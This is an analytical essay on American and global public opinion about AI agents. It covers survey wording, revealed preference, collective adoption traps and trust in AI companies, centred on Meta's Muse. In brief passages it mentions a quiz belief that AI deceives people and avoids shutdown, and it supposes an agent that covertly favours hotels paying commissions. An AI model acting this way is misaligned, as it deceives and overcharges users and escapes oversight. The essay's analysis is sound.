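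Some survey answers also depend on which alternative the question offers. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026 about banning AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. A pollster could therefore accurately report that most voters want a ban or that few do. People also tend to agree with a proposal when the question offers no alternative. In a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, more than two-thirds of likely voters agreed with a bill in Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, Common Dreams reported.

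Survey sponsors choose which alternatives respondents compare. Google commissioned Ipsos to run a survey in 21 countries in almost the same weeks as the Future of Life Institute's. Ipsos (2026) reported that 58% preferred fostering advances in science through AI innovation, while 41% preferred protecting affected industries through regulation. This wording makes regulation sound like a favor to old businesses, whereas the institute's questions compared it to the testing of medicines. Both sponsors could get useful results through wording alone, without distorting any answers. The American surveys by Pew, Gallup and AP-NORC deserve more weight because these organizations aren't campaigning for or selling AI and they recruit their panels at random.

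Party loyalty also makes opinion on AI unstable. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, based on an online survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, reports that confidence in AI to act in the public interest has fallen from 56% to 44% among Democrats since late 2024 and risen from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Overall confidence hardly changed, at 46%. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* similarly reports that concern about extinction has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals since 2023 and stayed at about 44% among conservatives. Supporters of both parties have had the same AI models and the same change of president, so many of them are probably following politicians, and the two groups could swap positions again.

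Surveys differ on whether younger or older people worry more about AI. In Pew's February survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Gallup found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. But in the AI Policy Institute's poll, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35.

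Both patterns could be real, because being concerned about AI is different from expecting it to do harm. But the AI Policy Institute used panels that anyone can join, and these can be badly wrong about young people. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the same question to its random panel. If Pew and Gallup are right about AI, companies can't count on a friendlier generation to replace today's skeptics, because the age group that uses chatbots most is also the most pessimistic about them.

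In Bryson Gillette's results, 72% of people who scored well on a quiz about what AI can do wanted superhuman AI halted or forbidden, compared with 49% of those who scored badly. These figures seem to contradict the idea, convenient for companies, that people worry only because they don't understand AI. However, the quiz marked people as correct if they believed that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, so people who already saw AI as dangerous were more likely to score well.

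The pattern reverses when people rate their own knowledge. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, from a study of many countries, links higher self-reported AI literacy with more trust and acceptance. But self-ratings are a poor guide to knowledge. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of AI, yet on average they judged 49% of 12 statements about it correctly, about the same as guessing.

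### From answers to behavior

General attitudes usually predict particular acts poorly, and a question predicts better the closer it comes to the act. Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard showed this in 1979 with women they had followed for two years. The women's attitude to birth control correlated at only 0.08 with whether they used the pill in that time, while their attitude to using the pill during those two years correlated at 0.57.

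By that standard, Pew's question about AI in daily life should be a poor predictor of whether someone will let Muse book a flight. The Rutgers figures fit this, since 48% of people who use AI every day say they are worried about it, compared with half of all adults. Tens of millions of people use AI despite their worries.

Voting is closer to what the surveys measure. Someone who tells AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast could express the same view by supporting a candidate who wants to slow it down. But a vote covers every issue at once, and AI is a low priority for most people. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named it as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but didn't put it in their top two. Some of them may not fully believe their answer, and others may think extinction is far off or that no candidate can prevent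 it.

Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, doesn't expect this indifference to last. He compares AI to abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that most Americans wanted to keep *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, but they gave little sign of how strongly voters would turn against Republicans after the Supreme Court overturned it. If Jain is right, current surveys could badly understate how much AI would affect people's votes after a disaster involving AI, or after they lost their jobs to it.

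## Whether using a product shows approval of it

Tens of millions of Americans use AI and also tell pollsters that it worries them. Under the second premise, that continued use amounts to acceptance, these people accept AI despite the worry they report.

Economists have a serious argument for treating use as evidence of approval. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring what people want from what they choose, an approach now known as revealed preference. If a customer buys coffee when she could have had tea for the same price, she prefers coffee, whatever she says. Choices are better evidence than survey answers because they have consequences for the person choosing. Someone who exaggerates her worries about AI to Pew loses nothing, but if she gives up ChatGPT, she loses its help with tasks such as writing cover letters.

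Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated in dollars how much users would lose without AI chatbots. In March 2026 they asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. They estimated from the share who accepted each sum that the average user would want $124.50, up from $98 the summer before. That comes to $172 billion a year across 115 million users. The main chatbot companies earned about $14 billion from consumers worldwide in 2025, so users seem to get far more value from chatbots than they pay for.

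The offers were hypothetical, so the answers were not quite choices. They also varied widely around the average. About half of users said they would give up chatbots for a month for $11, while 12% refused even $500. The economists found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued access, which suggests that people care more about having a chatbot than about whose it is. These results are some evidence that users approve of chatbots, but not that they approve of any one company's terms.

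A bigger problem is that people decide whether to use a product under conditions they did not choose. A worker deciding whether to use a chatbot can't change the fact that her colleagues use one and that her boss knows it. Her decision shows what she prefers under those conditions, but not whether she likes them.

### When other people bear the cost

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, raised one version of this problem in response to Zuckerberg's plan. He argued that if everyone gets personal superintelligence, business owners will get it too, and "they will personally choose to automate others' work, if they can" (quoted in Futurism).

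A shop owner who replaces her bookkeeper with an agent shows that she prefers the agent, but her choice doesn't show what the bookkeeper prefers, even though it harms him most. If he then uses an agent to look for his next job, he will count as another user. Brynjolfsson's team acknowledged that their $172 billion estimate leaves out such effects on others, good or bad.

### How a product can trap its own users

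The users themselves can also be worse off. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. They asked each student, in three situations, what it would take for them to deactivate their account for four weeks.

| Situation | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
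| The student quits and everyone else stays | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The student quits after the researchers have asked the other participants at the university to quit too | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participants at the university quit, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The economists gave students a reason to answer honestly. A computer would generate an offer for a selected student. If the student had asked for less than the offer, they would get the full offer for quitting. If they had asked for more, they would keep their account and get nothing. Asking for too much therefore couldn't raise the payment, but it could make them miss an offer they would have accepted.

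The standard way to value a product is to ask what people would need to give it up alone, as in the first row. By that measure TikTok does its users a lot of good. But the measure compares using TikTok with being *the only one without it*, which may be unpleasant precisely because everyone else has it. Bursztyn and colleagues write *u*(1, *X*) for what someone gets from using a free product when a share *X* of other people use it, and *u*(0, *X*) for what they get from going without. A world without the product counts as zero. Then

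value of keeping it when others have it = *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*)

value of the product existing at all = *u*(1, *X*)

For the average TikTok user, the first value is $55 and the second is −$24, so *u*(0, *X*) is −$79. This means that being the only student without TikTok is $79 worse than being on a campus where nobody has it. Students use TikTok partly to avoid that loss, which exists only because other students use it.

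Averages can mislead here too. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 60% of TikTok users were in a product market trap, meaning they would have paid to get everyone off the platform, compared with only 46% of Instagram users. Students who used TikTok would have paid an average of $24 to remove it, and including non-users, who felt more strongly, raises that average to $43.

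The economists asked students who preferred a world without the platform why they still used it. Of those on Instagram, 76% mentioned a fear of missing out. Of those on TikTok, 40% mentioned this fear and 33% mentioned addiction, which can keep people using a product they don't approve of even if nobody else uses it.

Dislike of big technology companies probably doesn't explain these results. The economists ran the same experiment with map apps, which are useful whether or not a student's friends have them, and students still put a positive value on the apps when everyone would have to quit together.

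The study has real weaknesses, so its exact dollar amounts deserve less confidence than the change of sign. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those most attached to the apps may have refused, though 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without it. The mass deactivation never happened, because it depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university. In the later wave, on Instagram and maps, participants had put the chance of reaching that share at about 45%.

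### The same trap with an agent

An agent could trap people in the same way if it helps them mainly by putting them ahead of others. Suppose Ana and Ben are looking for an apartment in the same neighborhood. If only one of them has an agent that watches the listings all night and applies within minutes, that person gains 3 points and the other loses 3. If both have agents, the advantages cancel out, since there are no more apartments than before. Anyone who uses an agent also loses 1 point for giving a company their payslips and bank statements. Ana's result comes first in each cell.

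| | Ben has no agent | Ben has an agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana has no agent** | 0, 0 | −3, +2 |
| **Ana has an agent** | +2, −3 | −1, −1 |

Ana does better with an agent whether Ben has none (+2 instead of 0) or has one (−1 instead of −3). The same goes for Ben. So both get agents and end up at −1, although both would prefer that neither had one. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both would keep using the company's product, and an economist who asked Ana what she would need in return for giving up her agent while Ben kept his would find that she values it at 2 points.

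The result changes if the agent also does something useful that doesn't depend on beating anyone. Suppose it saves each user 2 points' worth of form-filling. Then both end up at +1 and there is no trap. In general, let *b* be the benefit that doesn't depend on others, *e* the competitive edge and *c* the downside of using the agent. Each person adopts if *b* + *e* is greater than *c*, and everyone regrets it if *b* is less than *c*. So there is a trap only if *b* < *c* < *b* + *e*.

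Planning dinner is nearly all *b*, while applying for jobs, apartments or concert tickets involves a lot of *e*. Most people will use an agent for both kinds of task, so we can't tell from the number of users whether they are glad that agents exist.

Ana and Ben could agree not to use agents, but a million apartment hunters would find that much harder. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), a game-theory paper on how people use AI, draws on Mancur Olson's explanation that in a larger group, each member gets a smaller share of what the group achieves and is more tempted to leave the effort to others.

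People's behavior may not show that they would have liked to cooperate. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models people choosing AI agents to act for them, starting with a world without AI in which some people have cooperative preferences. When there are too few of these people, everyone acts selfishly, and an observer who saw only their choices would conclude that nobody wanted to cooperate.

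### Pressure from rivals and employers

There is good evidence of such pressure with AI itself. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with parents of teenagers, including 1,992 parents in the two main experiments. Parents were asked what they would pay for a three-month premium chatbot subscription for their child, worth $60, if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. One in a hundred parents received either the subscription or money, depending on their answers. Parents would pay about $11 more, an increase of over 60%, when 80% of other teenagers used AI than when 20% did.

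The economists told some of the parents about a field experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to a chatbot later did nearly 20% worse on a quantitative test without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about what AI does to children's skills, but in the main experiment they were still willing to pay about as much as before. However, 57% of them preferred that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of parents who had not heard about the risk.

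Telling parents that more teenagers used AI did not significantly raise their opinion of its quality or lower their support for a ban. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that parents see wide use as a sign that a product is good. When the economists asked parents who supported a ban why they let their own child use AI, the most common reason, given by about 20%, was that the child would otherwise fall behind.

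This is close to a collective trap, though unlike the social media study of students, the experiment did not ask parents to put a price on everyone giving up AI. Schooling is also unusually competitive, so the result may not apply to other uses of AI. A parent who buys a chatbot subscription to protect her child's class rank may be happy for an agent to order the groceries.

Employers can leave people with even less choice. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 48.6% of chatbot users used one for work, and those who did valued access more, other things being equal. Chatbots may help them a great deal, or their jobs may have become hard to do without one. The same difficulty arose in the research on office software behind UTAUT. Venkatesh's team found that other people's views affected workers' intentions to use a system only where the employer required them to use it. If a worker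 logs in only because a manager checks and he wants to keep his job, his use of the system doesn't show that he approves of it.

### Using something without deciding to

People sometimes use a product because somebody else switched it on. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically. Employees could opt out at any time, but 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired the year before, who had to sign up. The new employees were probably not that much keener on saving.

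Similarly, many people who read the AI summaries in their search results only wanted to look something up. Defaults will probably matter less for agents than for search, because an agent can't do much until people connect their email or bank account, which is usually a deliberate decision.

People can choose to use an agent without approving of its terms. Someone may choose Muse because it finds cheap flights well and never look for the setting on training data, so her choice is evidence that she values the flight search but not that she accepts how her data is used. People who do know the terms may still feel that objecting is useless, and this resignation is especially common with personal data.

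### Mixed feelings, and approval without use

Many people have no settled view for their choices to reveal. A survey of 1,505 American adults that Elon University ran in May 2026 found hope and fear about AI in the same people. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, report that 65% had used a chatbot in the past week. Users were far more likely to say that AI had improved their abilities than that it had worsened them:

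| Effect of AI on the user's own... | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation to learn new skills | 52% | 5% |
| Written communication | 49% | 6% |
| Creativity | 45% | 8% |
| Critical thinking | 42% | 8% |
| Social skills | 18% | 9% |

Yet 64% of all adults agreed that AI will undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks, and 69% expected it to weaken bonds between people. Since 65% reported using a chatbot weekly, at least 29% of adults (65% + 64% − 100%), or almost half of weekly users, must both use one weekly and expect this loss of purpose. The true level of use may be lower, since three months earlier Pew found that only 49% used chatbots at all, but even then the two groups would have to overlap.

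The 64% is probably somewhat inflated, because respondents had to choose between that statement and one saying that AI would help people find greater purpose. Still, people saw themselves very differently from others. Only 15% of adults were confident that people in general will keep their ability to think critically, but users mostly thought that their own had improved or stayed the same. Some of this difference is surely vanity, but it is also consistent with AI helping each user while widespread use worries them.

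Rainie and Anderson also found signs of approval. More users always or very often felt curious (45%) or optimistic (28%) than anxious (13%). Among adults, 39% expected technology companies to be very or extremely effective at helping people adapt to AI, a higher share than for universities, employers or government.

People can also approve of a product they would not use themselves. Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, asked 200 American adults about chatbots and robots that notice people's needs, such as one that raises the alarm when an elderly parent falls or suggests a break from work. For each of 12 scenarios, participants rated whether they would seek out the service for themselves and whether they would be glad it existed for others who wanted it.

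In all 12, people supported the agent for others more than they wanted it for themselves. The average gap was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or slightly less than one step on the five-point scale participants used. Counting users would therefore understate how many people are content for these agents to exist.

The sample is small and came from an online panel on which half the participants use a chatbot daily. Participants could also easily be glad for people who want an agent, particularly after being told to assume that it does its job at least as well as an average human. But these results probably differ from those on social media mainly because the products affect non-users differently. A fall alarm in a neighbor's house does a non-user no harm. Students do seem to be worse off when everyone else is on TikTok, and 83% of those who didn't use it would have paid to have others quit. Non-users'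 tolerance for personal agents will depend on whether the agents turn out to be more like fall alarms or more like TikTok.

### Would adoption by billions show that alignment is solved?

In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg infers much more from use than that people are content. He argues that use and scrutiny by billions of people would mean alignment to individuals had been solved, because people won't adopt agents they don't trust and won't trust agents that act against their interests.

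The inference from wide use to alignment is logically valid. If misaligned agents lose people's trust, and people don't use what they distrust, then agents in wide use must be aligned. An agent that regularly booked the wrong flights would not reach a billion users, and there is some evidence that users reject products that work badly. In the Elon survey, 51% of users said they had abandoned a chatbot because it performed poorly or inaccurately, and 66% said they check its answers against other sources.

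But people can adopt things they distrust. The parents who learned about the risks of AI still wanted it for their children, and Bursztyn and colleagues concluded that "social pressure rather than trust" can drive adoption. In the Elon survey, 22% of chatbot users said they had felt manipulated. Some may have since switched chatbots, but they had not stopped using them altogether.

Users also can't punish a company for harm they don't notice. Suppose an agent favors hotels that pay its maker a commission, and each booking costs the user $15 more than the best alternative. The room is pleasant and the price looks fair, so the user comes back. A billion people could lose $15 a trip this way without any of them noticing. Zuckerberg's condition that people *scrutinize* the agents is meant to deal with such cases, and it has some force, because a journalist who compared a few thousand bookings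 might well uncover the pattern. But then the evidence of alignment would be the scrutiny rather than the use, and a company can have a billion users without giving outsiders the means to check. Scrutiny also becomes harder as agents become more capable than the people judging them. Already, 56% of chatbot users think AI models are smarter than themselves.

Later in the essay, Zuckerberg writes that for billions of people to adopt and trust agents, alignment with their interests must "by definition" have been solved. If so, the number of users can't be evidence of alignment, because one would have to show that the agents are aligned before counting their users as having adopted them in his sense.

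Agents that serve their users perfectly may still produce a result that those users don't like. Ana's and Ben's agents did exactly what their owners wanted, and both owners ended up worse off. In a similar case, Zuckerberg argues in the essay that a superintelligent lawyer would give one person an unfair advantage in court if nobody else had one, but that justice would be fairer and more efficient than it is today if everyone did. He may be right about courts, where rich people can already buy better lawyers. But the same reasoning, that everyone should have one because one person might, leads Ana and Ben to −1.

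He could reply that somebody will build superintelligence, so the real alternative is a world in which only a few institutions have it. That is a reasonable argument for spreading the technology widely. However, people who accept an agent because the alternative is worse may be resigned to it without approving of it.

Use is better evidence of approval while agents are still unusual. Hardly anyone needs Muse to keep up with others yet, so the people who stay with it probably like it. If it reaches billions of people, landlords, employers and friends will by then expect everyone to have an agent, and going without one will be harder. The number of users would then be much weaker evidence of what they think of it.

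## Trust in the companies

The third premise is that neither distrust of the companies nor worry about privacy will keep people from giving an agent what it needs. The part about distrust could be true because people trust the companies, or because they distrust them but use the agents anyway.

### Trust and reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Someone who trusts another person depends on that person's good will, and so can be betrayed. Her example of reliance was Immanuel Kant, whose neighbors are said to have told the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one day, Baier wrote, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they relied on his habits and not on his good will towards them.

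People often rely on a company because it is predictable, without trusting it. Someone who thinks badly of Meta may still send fifty WhatsApp messages a day because they always arrive. In December 2025, YouGov found that 35% of American adults used AI tools at least weekly, while 5% trusted AI a lot. So at least six in seven weekly users did not trust it a lot, though many may have trusted it somewhat.

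Reliance is harder to sustain with an agent. Baier described trusting as leaving something one cares about in another's hands, with some discretion over how to look after it. An agent that negotiates a bill or decides which emails can wait has a great deal of discretion, while a messaging app has almost none, and the agent's user can't list in advance everything it shouldn't do. She can believe that the company means well, check the agent's work, or count on the company's fear of lawsuits and bad press. The last is still reliance, and it is often sensible, as when people eat in restaurants without any view of the owner's character.

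Baier also proposed a test of whether a trusting relationship is morally sound. The relationship fails if one side relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other learned of that reliance. A company that relies on its users never finding the setting for training data fails this test, because some users would look for the setting if they knew.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, is the best-known account in organizational research of why people trust. It gives three grounds for trusting someone. Ability is skill at the task in question. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in doing so. Integrity is keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable.

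Suppose Dana's agent switches her car insurance. It reads the small print of eleven policies, fills out the forms correctly and saves her $200 a year, so she rates the company's ability highly. But she rates the company low on benevolence, because she suspects the agent considered only insurers that pay the company a fee, and low on integrity, because the company promised not to keep her documents and then changed its terms. Dana may keep using the agent for insurance, since she can compare prices herself, but she has more reason to hesitate before asking it which of two surgeons to choose.

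Mayer and colleagues also argued that people take a risk on someone when their trust exceeds the risk they see. Dana can therefore give the agent her recipes but not her medical letters, even if her trust in the company stays the same. A survey that finds 30% of people trust a company doesn't show how much those people would let its agent do, or whether the other 70% would let it do anything.

### What Americans think of AI companies

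Most surveys about AI companies measure whether people expect them to behave well, which is closer to trust in their benevolence and integrity than in their ability. The results are unfavorable. In November 2026, 33% of American adults were confident that technology company leaders would act in the public's best interests, the lowest share for any group Pew asked about (Ludwig, 2026, *Key finding*).

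In Pew's February survey, which asked about AI specifically, Gottfried and colleagues found that 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Chatbot use spread despite this distrust, and the distrust did not fade as use grew. The same was true of concern about AI in general. Lack of confidence in the companies fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans but rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats.

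Gallup found even less trust. In its survey with Bentley University, 27% of respondents trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and 41% had no trust at all. However, Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) shows that the question referred to "businesses" in general. Respondents may have been thinking of their employer or health insurer, so the result is weaker evidence about trust in Meta and OpenAI than about trust in AI in ordinary commerce.

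The polling company Morning Consult asked more detailed questions in May 2026. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives the share of 1,048 American adults who agreed with various statements about American AI companies. Six of the statements fit the three grounds of trust fairly well.

| Statement about AI companies | Closest ground | Agree |
|---|---|---|
| They make information easier to access | Ability | 31% |
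| Their products help people do their jobs more effectively | Ability | 24% |
| They build products that are useful for normal people | Ability | 21% |
| They sincerely want to limit the harm their products do | Benevolence | 13% |
| They are upfront about limitations and risks | Integrity | 13% |
| Their leaders are generally credible and trustworthy | Integrity | 12% |

Many people seem to share Dana's view that the companies are better at making things than at looking after people. In the Elon University survey, 39% expected technology companies to be very effective at helping people adapt, but they were mostly judging competence. A company can be very good at teaching people to use its product without putting their interests first.

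Few people agreed with the statement about leaders, but only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the AI companies. At least 60% endorsed neither view, so the companies could still win or lose their trust.

People who distrust the companies don't necessarily want the government to take charge. In Pew's survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, so at least a quarter of adults doubted both the companies and the government. On Morning Consult's measure of net trust to use AI responsibly (the share who thought an institution could be trusted minus the share who thought it couldn't), AI companies scored −14, large technology companies −18 and the federal government −28. An AI company could benefit from this, because people who trust nobody in authority may settle for whichever company has the best product.

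### Particular brands and leaders

People are more trusting of brands they can name. In March and April 2026, Morning Consult asked Americans whether they trusted each of several AI brands "to do the right thing". The table combines "a lot" and "some" into one group, and "not much" and "not at all" into another.

| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% |
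| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% |

More people trust than distrust each of these brands, although AI companies as a group scored −14. The questions differ, and people may also judge a product they have used more generously than an industry they read about.

Equal shares of Americans trust Meta AI and Gemini, but twice as many distrust Meta AI as distrust Gemini. Meta also has the fewest undecided people left to win over, since most have already made up their minds. In the year to April 2026, Meta AI's net trust (the share who trust it minus the share who don't) fell by 5 points, while Gemini's rose by 6. These figures predate Muse, so they describe Meta's reputation when it launched its agent.

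Polls about the executives look much worse, partly because of how pollsters ask. In August 2026 the broadcaster CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine technology leaders they trusted to act responsibly on AI. TechSpot reported that Microsoft's Satya Nadella came top with 35%, followed by OpenAI's Sam Altman (31%), Elon Musk (30%) and Zuckerberg (29%). Dario Amodei of Anthropic got 24%. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) instead gives the share who don't trust each leader, such as 71% for Zuckerberg.

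The 29% and 71% add up to 100%, so the published results have no separate category for people who had never heard of the person or had no view. This probably lowers the trust scores of less famous executives most, because people are unlikely to say they trust someone whose name they don't recognize. Amodei scored below Zuckerberg even though Anthropic ranked 15th for reputation among 100 highly visible brands in a poll reported by Axios (2026).

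A January 2026 poll that did offer "no opinion" supports this reading. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against the power of big technology companies, reported that 44% had no opinion of Altman, while only 18% had none of Zuckerberg. About a third viewed Zuckerberg favorably and about half unfavorably. Zuckerberg's low score among young adults is therefore better evidence of real dislike than Amodei's.

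Amodei has described the industry's problem as "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that grew out of decades of skepticism towards large institutions, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). That may explain some of the distrust, but not the difference in trust between Meta AI and Gemini, since Meta and Google are both large institutions.

### Distrusted industries with many customers

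Morning Consult ranks AI as the tenth most distrusted of 198 product categories. Tobacco is the most distrusted, and dating apps, ticket sellers and prescription medicines are also distrusted more than AI. British opinion is similar. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons aren't fans of AI companies. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular.

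All of these industries have plenty of customers, but for reasons that may not carry over to personal agents. Smokers are addicted, and concertgoers often have only one place to buy a ticket. A patient may take a pill from a company she distrusts because a regulator has examined the drug and her doctor has prescribed it. Personal agents have no equivalent of the prescribing doctor, so their users depend more directly on the company.

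Trust is much higher in most of the countries where a company would have to find billions of users. Morning Consult measured net trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries and found 80 points in Nigeria, 73 in India, 56 in Brazil and 55 in Indonesia, compared with 18 in the United States, 11 in the United Kingdom and 3 in Canada. Net trust rose over the previous year in most of the countries for which Laughlin gives a trend, but fell in the United States, Canada and Australia.

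ChatGPT's score may not apply to Meta, which has its own history in each of these places, and online polls in poorer countries over-represent richer and more urban people. But a gap of more than 50 points between India and the United States is too large to dismiss, so American distrust is a poor guide to whether Indians will use an agent in WhatsApp.

### Meta's record

Meta's history includes the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which broke in March 2018, when the company was still called Facebook. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, collected data through a personality quiz on Facebook that about 300,000 people installed. Facebook's rules at the time also let apps gather information about their users' friends, so Kogan obtained data on up to 87 million people. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Many people think the firm oversold what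 it could do with the data, according to Social Media Today. But nearly all of those 87 million people had never agreed to take part.

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. The FTC alleged that Facebook had violated a 2012 order by misleading users about how much control they had over their personal information. It also alleged that Facebook had asked people for their phone numbers to make their accounts more secure, then used the numbers for advertising without properly telling them. The penalty equaled about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it was too lenient.

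A European case is even closer to the promises Meta now makes about Muse. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the European Commission that it could not reliably match people's accounts on the two services automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp changed its terms so it could link users' phone numbers to their Facebook identities. In 2017 the Commission found that the matching had already been possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this, and it fined Facebook €110 million for misleading it.

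WhatsApp finished encrypting all messages between its users in 2016, and Meta has kept that protection since. This commitment, which was built into the technology, has lasted longer than one that depended on company policy. That is only one pair of cases, but it gives people a reason to trust the promised private mode more than Meta's assurances about how it will use data it can read.

The News International reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion to settle a bipartisan lawsuit over the effects of social media on young users, and to set a default limit of two hours a day for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram. The maximum is more than three times the FTC penalty for misuse of data, though Meta may pay less. The settlement leaves the allegations unproven, but the case bears directly on benevolence because it was about whether Meta's products hurt some of the people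 who use them most.

None of these cases cast much doubt on Meta's ability, and their effects on its business varied widely. Facebook came last for consumer trust in Business Insider's 2019 Digital Trust Report, according to Social Media Today. Yet its daily users had grown through the Cambridge Analytica scandal, from 1.40 billion at the end of 2017 to 1.52 billion a year later.

Libra, by contrast, never launched. Facebook announced this digital currency in 2019 for payments inside its apps, but governments objected to the company gaining so much power over money, and Visa, Mastercard and PayPal withdrew their support. Users might well have liked Libra, but institutions that distrusted Facebook acted before users could choose it. Muse also depends on outside institutions, such as banks and shops, that can refuse to deal with it.

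### Who pays for the agent

People who doubt that Meta means well often point to how it earns its money. Advertisers pay Meta to influence the people who use its apps, and an agent is supposed to serve those same people. PPC Land, an online marketing trade publication, found that the word "advertising" does not appear in Zuckerberg's 6,542-word August essay. Meta's advertising revenue in a single quarter was $59.36 billion, or about $16 for each of its roughly 3.6 billion daily users, a rate of about $65 a year.

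Meta plans to fund Muse through subscriptions and transaction fees, and says it keeps Muse's data away from its advertising systems. If it keeps to this, the most obvious conflict of interest disappears. Meta would not, for example, use Muse's data about a user's divorce to help a law firm target her with ads.

Subscriptions give a company a good reason to please the user, who can cancel. But most people will use the free version, and transaction fees create a conflict of interest. The company earns a fee if the user buys a new coat but nothing if the agent advises her to keep her old one. It also has a reason to favor shops that pay a fee.

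A hypothetical example shows how strong that motive could become. If the fee were 2%, a $200 purchase (about the average on Muse) would bring in $4. A free user who made 16 such purchases a year, a little more than one a month, would be worth as much to Meta as the average person who sees its ads. Meta could therefore do well from free users without any advertising, and it would gain from every extra purchase that Muse persuaded them to make.

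Travel agents and mortgage brokers have similar conflicts of interest, and many customers are happy with them. Competition helps, since users can leave an AI agent that nags them to spend. It helps less when the bias is too small to notice, as with the hotel bookings that cost each traveler an extra $15.

Meta will also face financial pressure to change its present terms. PPC Land reports that Meta spent $31.08 billion on capital investment in the second quarter of 2026, which left free cash flow of only $784 million. It will need large returns on that investment. WhatsApp's founders disliked advertising and kept it out of the app, but in 2025 Meta began to place ads in the app's Updates tab. That precedent doesn't make ads in Muse inevitable, but it gives users a reason not to treat Meta's current plans as a promise about the future.

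### The reply that trust follows performance

Defenders of the third premise can reply that distrust fades once a product proves useful. Social Media Today supports part of this reply, arguing that usefulness has tended to outweigh privacy concerns, though it still thought it unlikely that many people would give Meta that much access to their lives. Mayer and colleagues' model offers some theoretical support, because in it the results of taking a risk affect later judgments of the trusted party's ability, benevolence and integrity.

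Results are better evidence of some of these than of others. Dana learns about the agent's ability every time it fills out a form, but a hundred correct forms are weak evidence of the company's benevolence. She learns about that only when the company's interests conflict with hers and she can see whose it put first.

The American trend fits this distinction. Average net trust in ten AI brands, as measured by Morning Consult, rose along with chatbot use until October 2025, when it peaked at about 12 points. By April 2026 it had fallen to 8.5, even though use kept rising and the models kept improving. Laughlin notes that the fall coincided with news of layoffs attributed to AI, deepfakes, and mental health and privacy incidents involving chatbots. In Japan, though, trust in ChatGPT and Gemini has risen along with use, so good performance may build trust where little happens to undermine it.

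Young Americans already use AI more than older Americans do, so better performance alone may not win them over. Stewart and Tanner (2026) argue in *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z’s trust in AI* that regaining the trust of Generation Z, roughly people born since 1997, will take legal protections for labor, intellectual property and the environment. A young illustrator who objects to how companies trained an agent would still object if the agent improved, and she would object more strongly if it took her clients.

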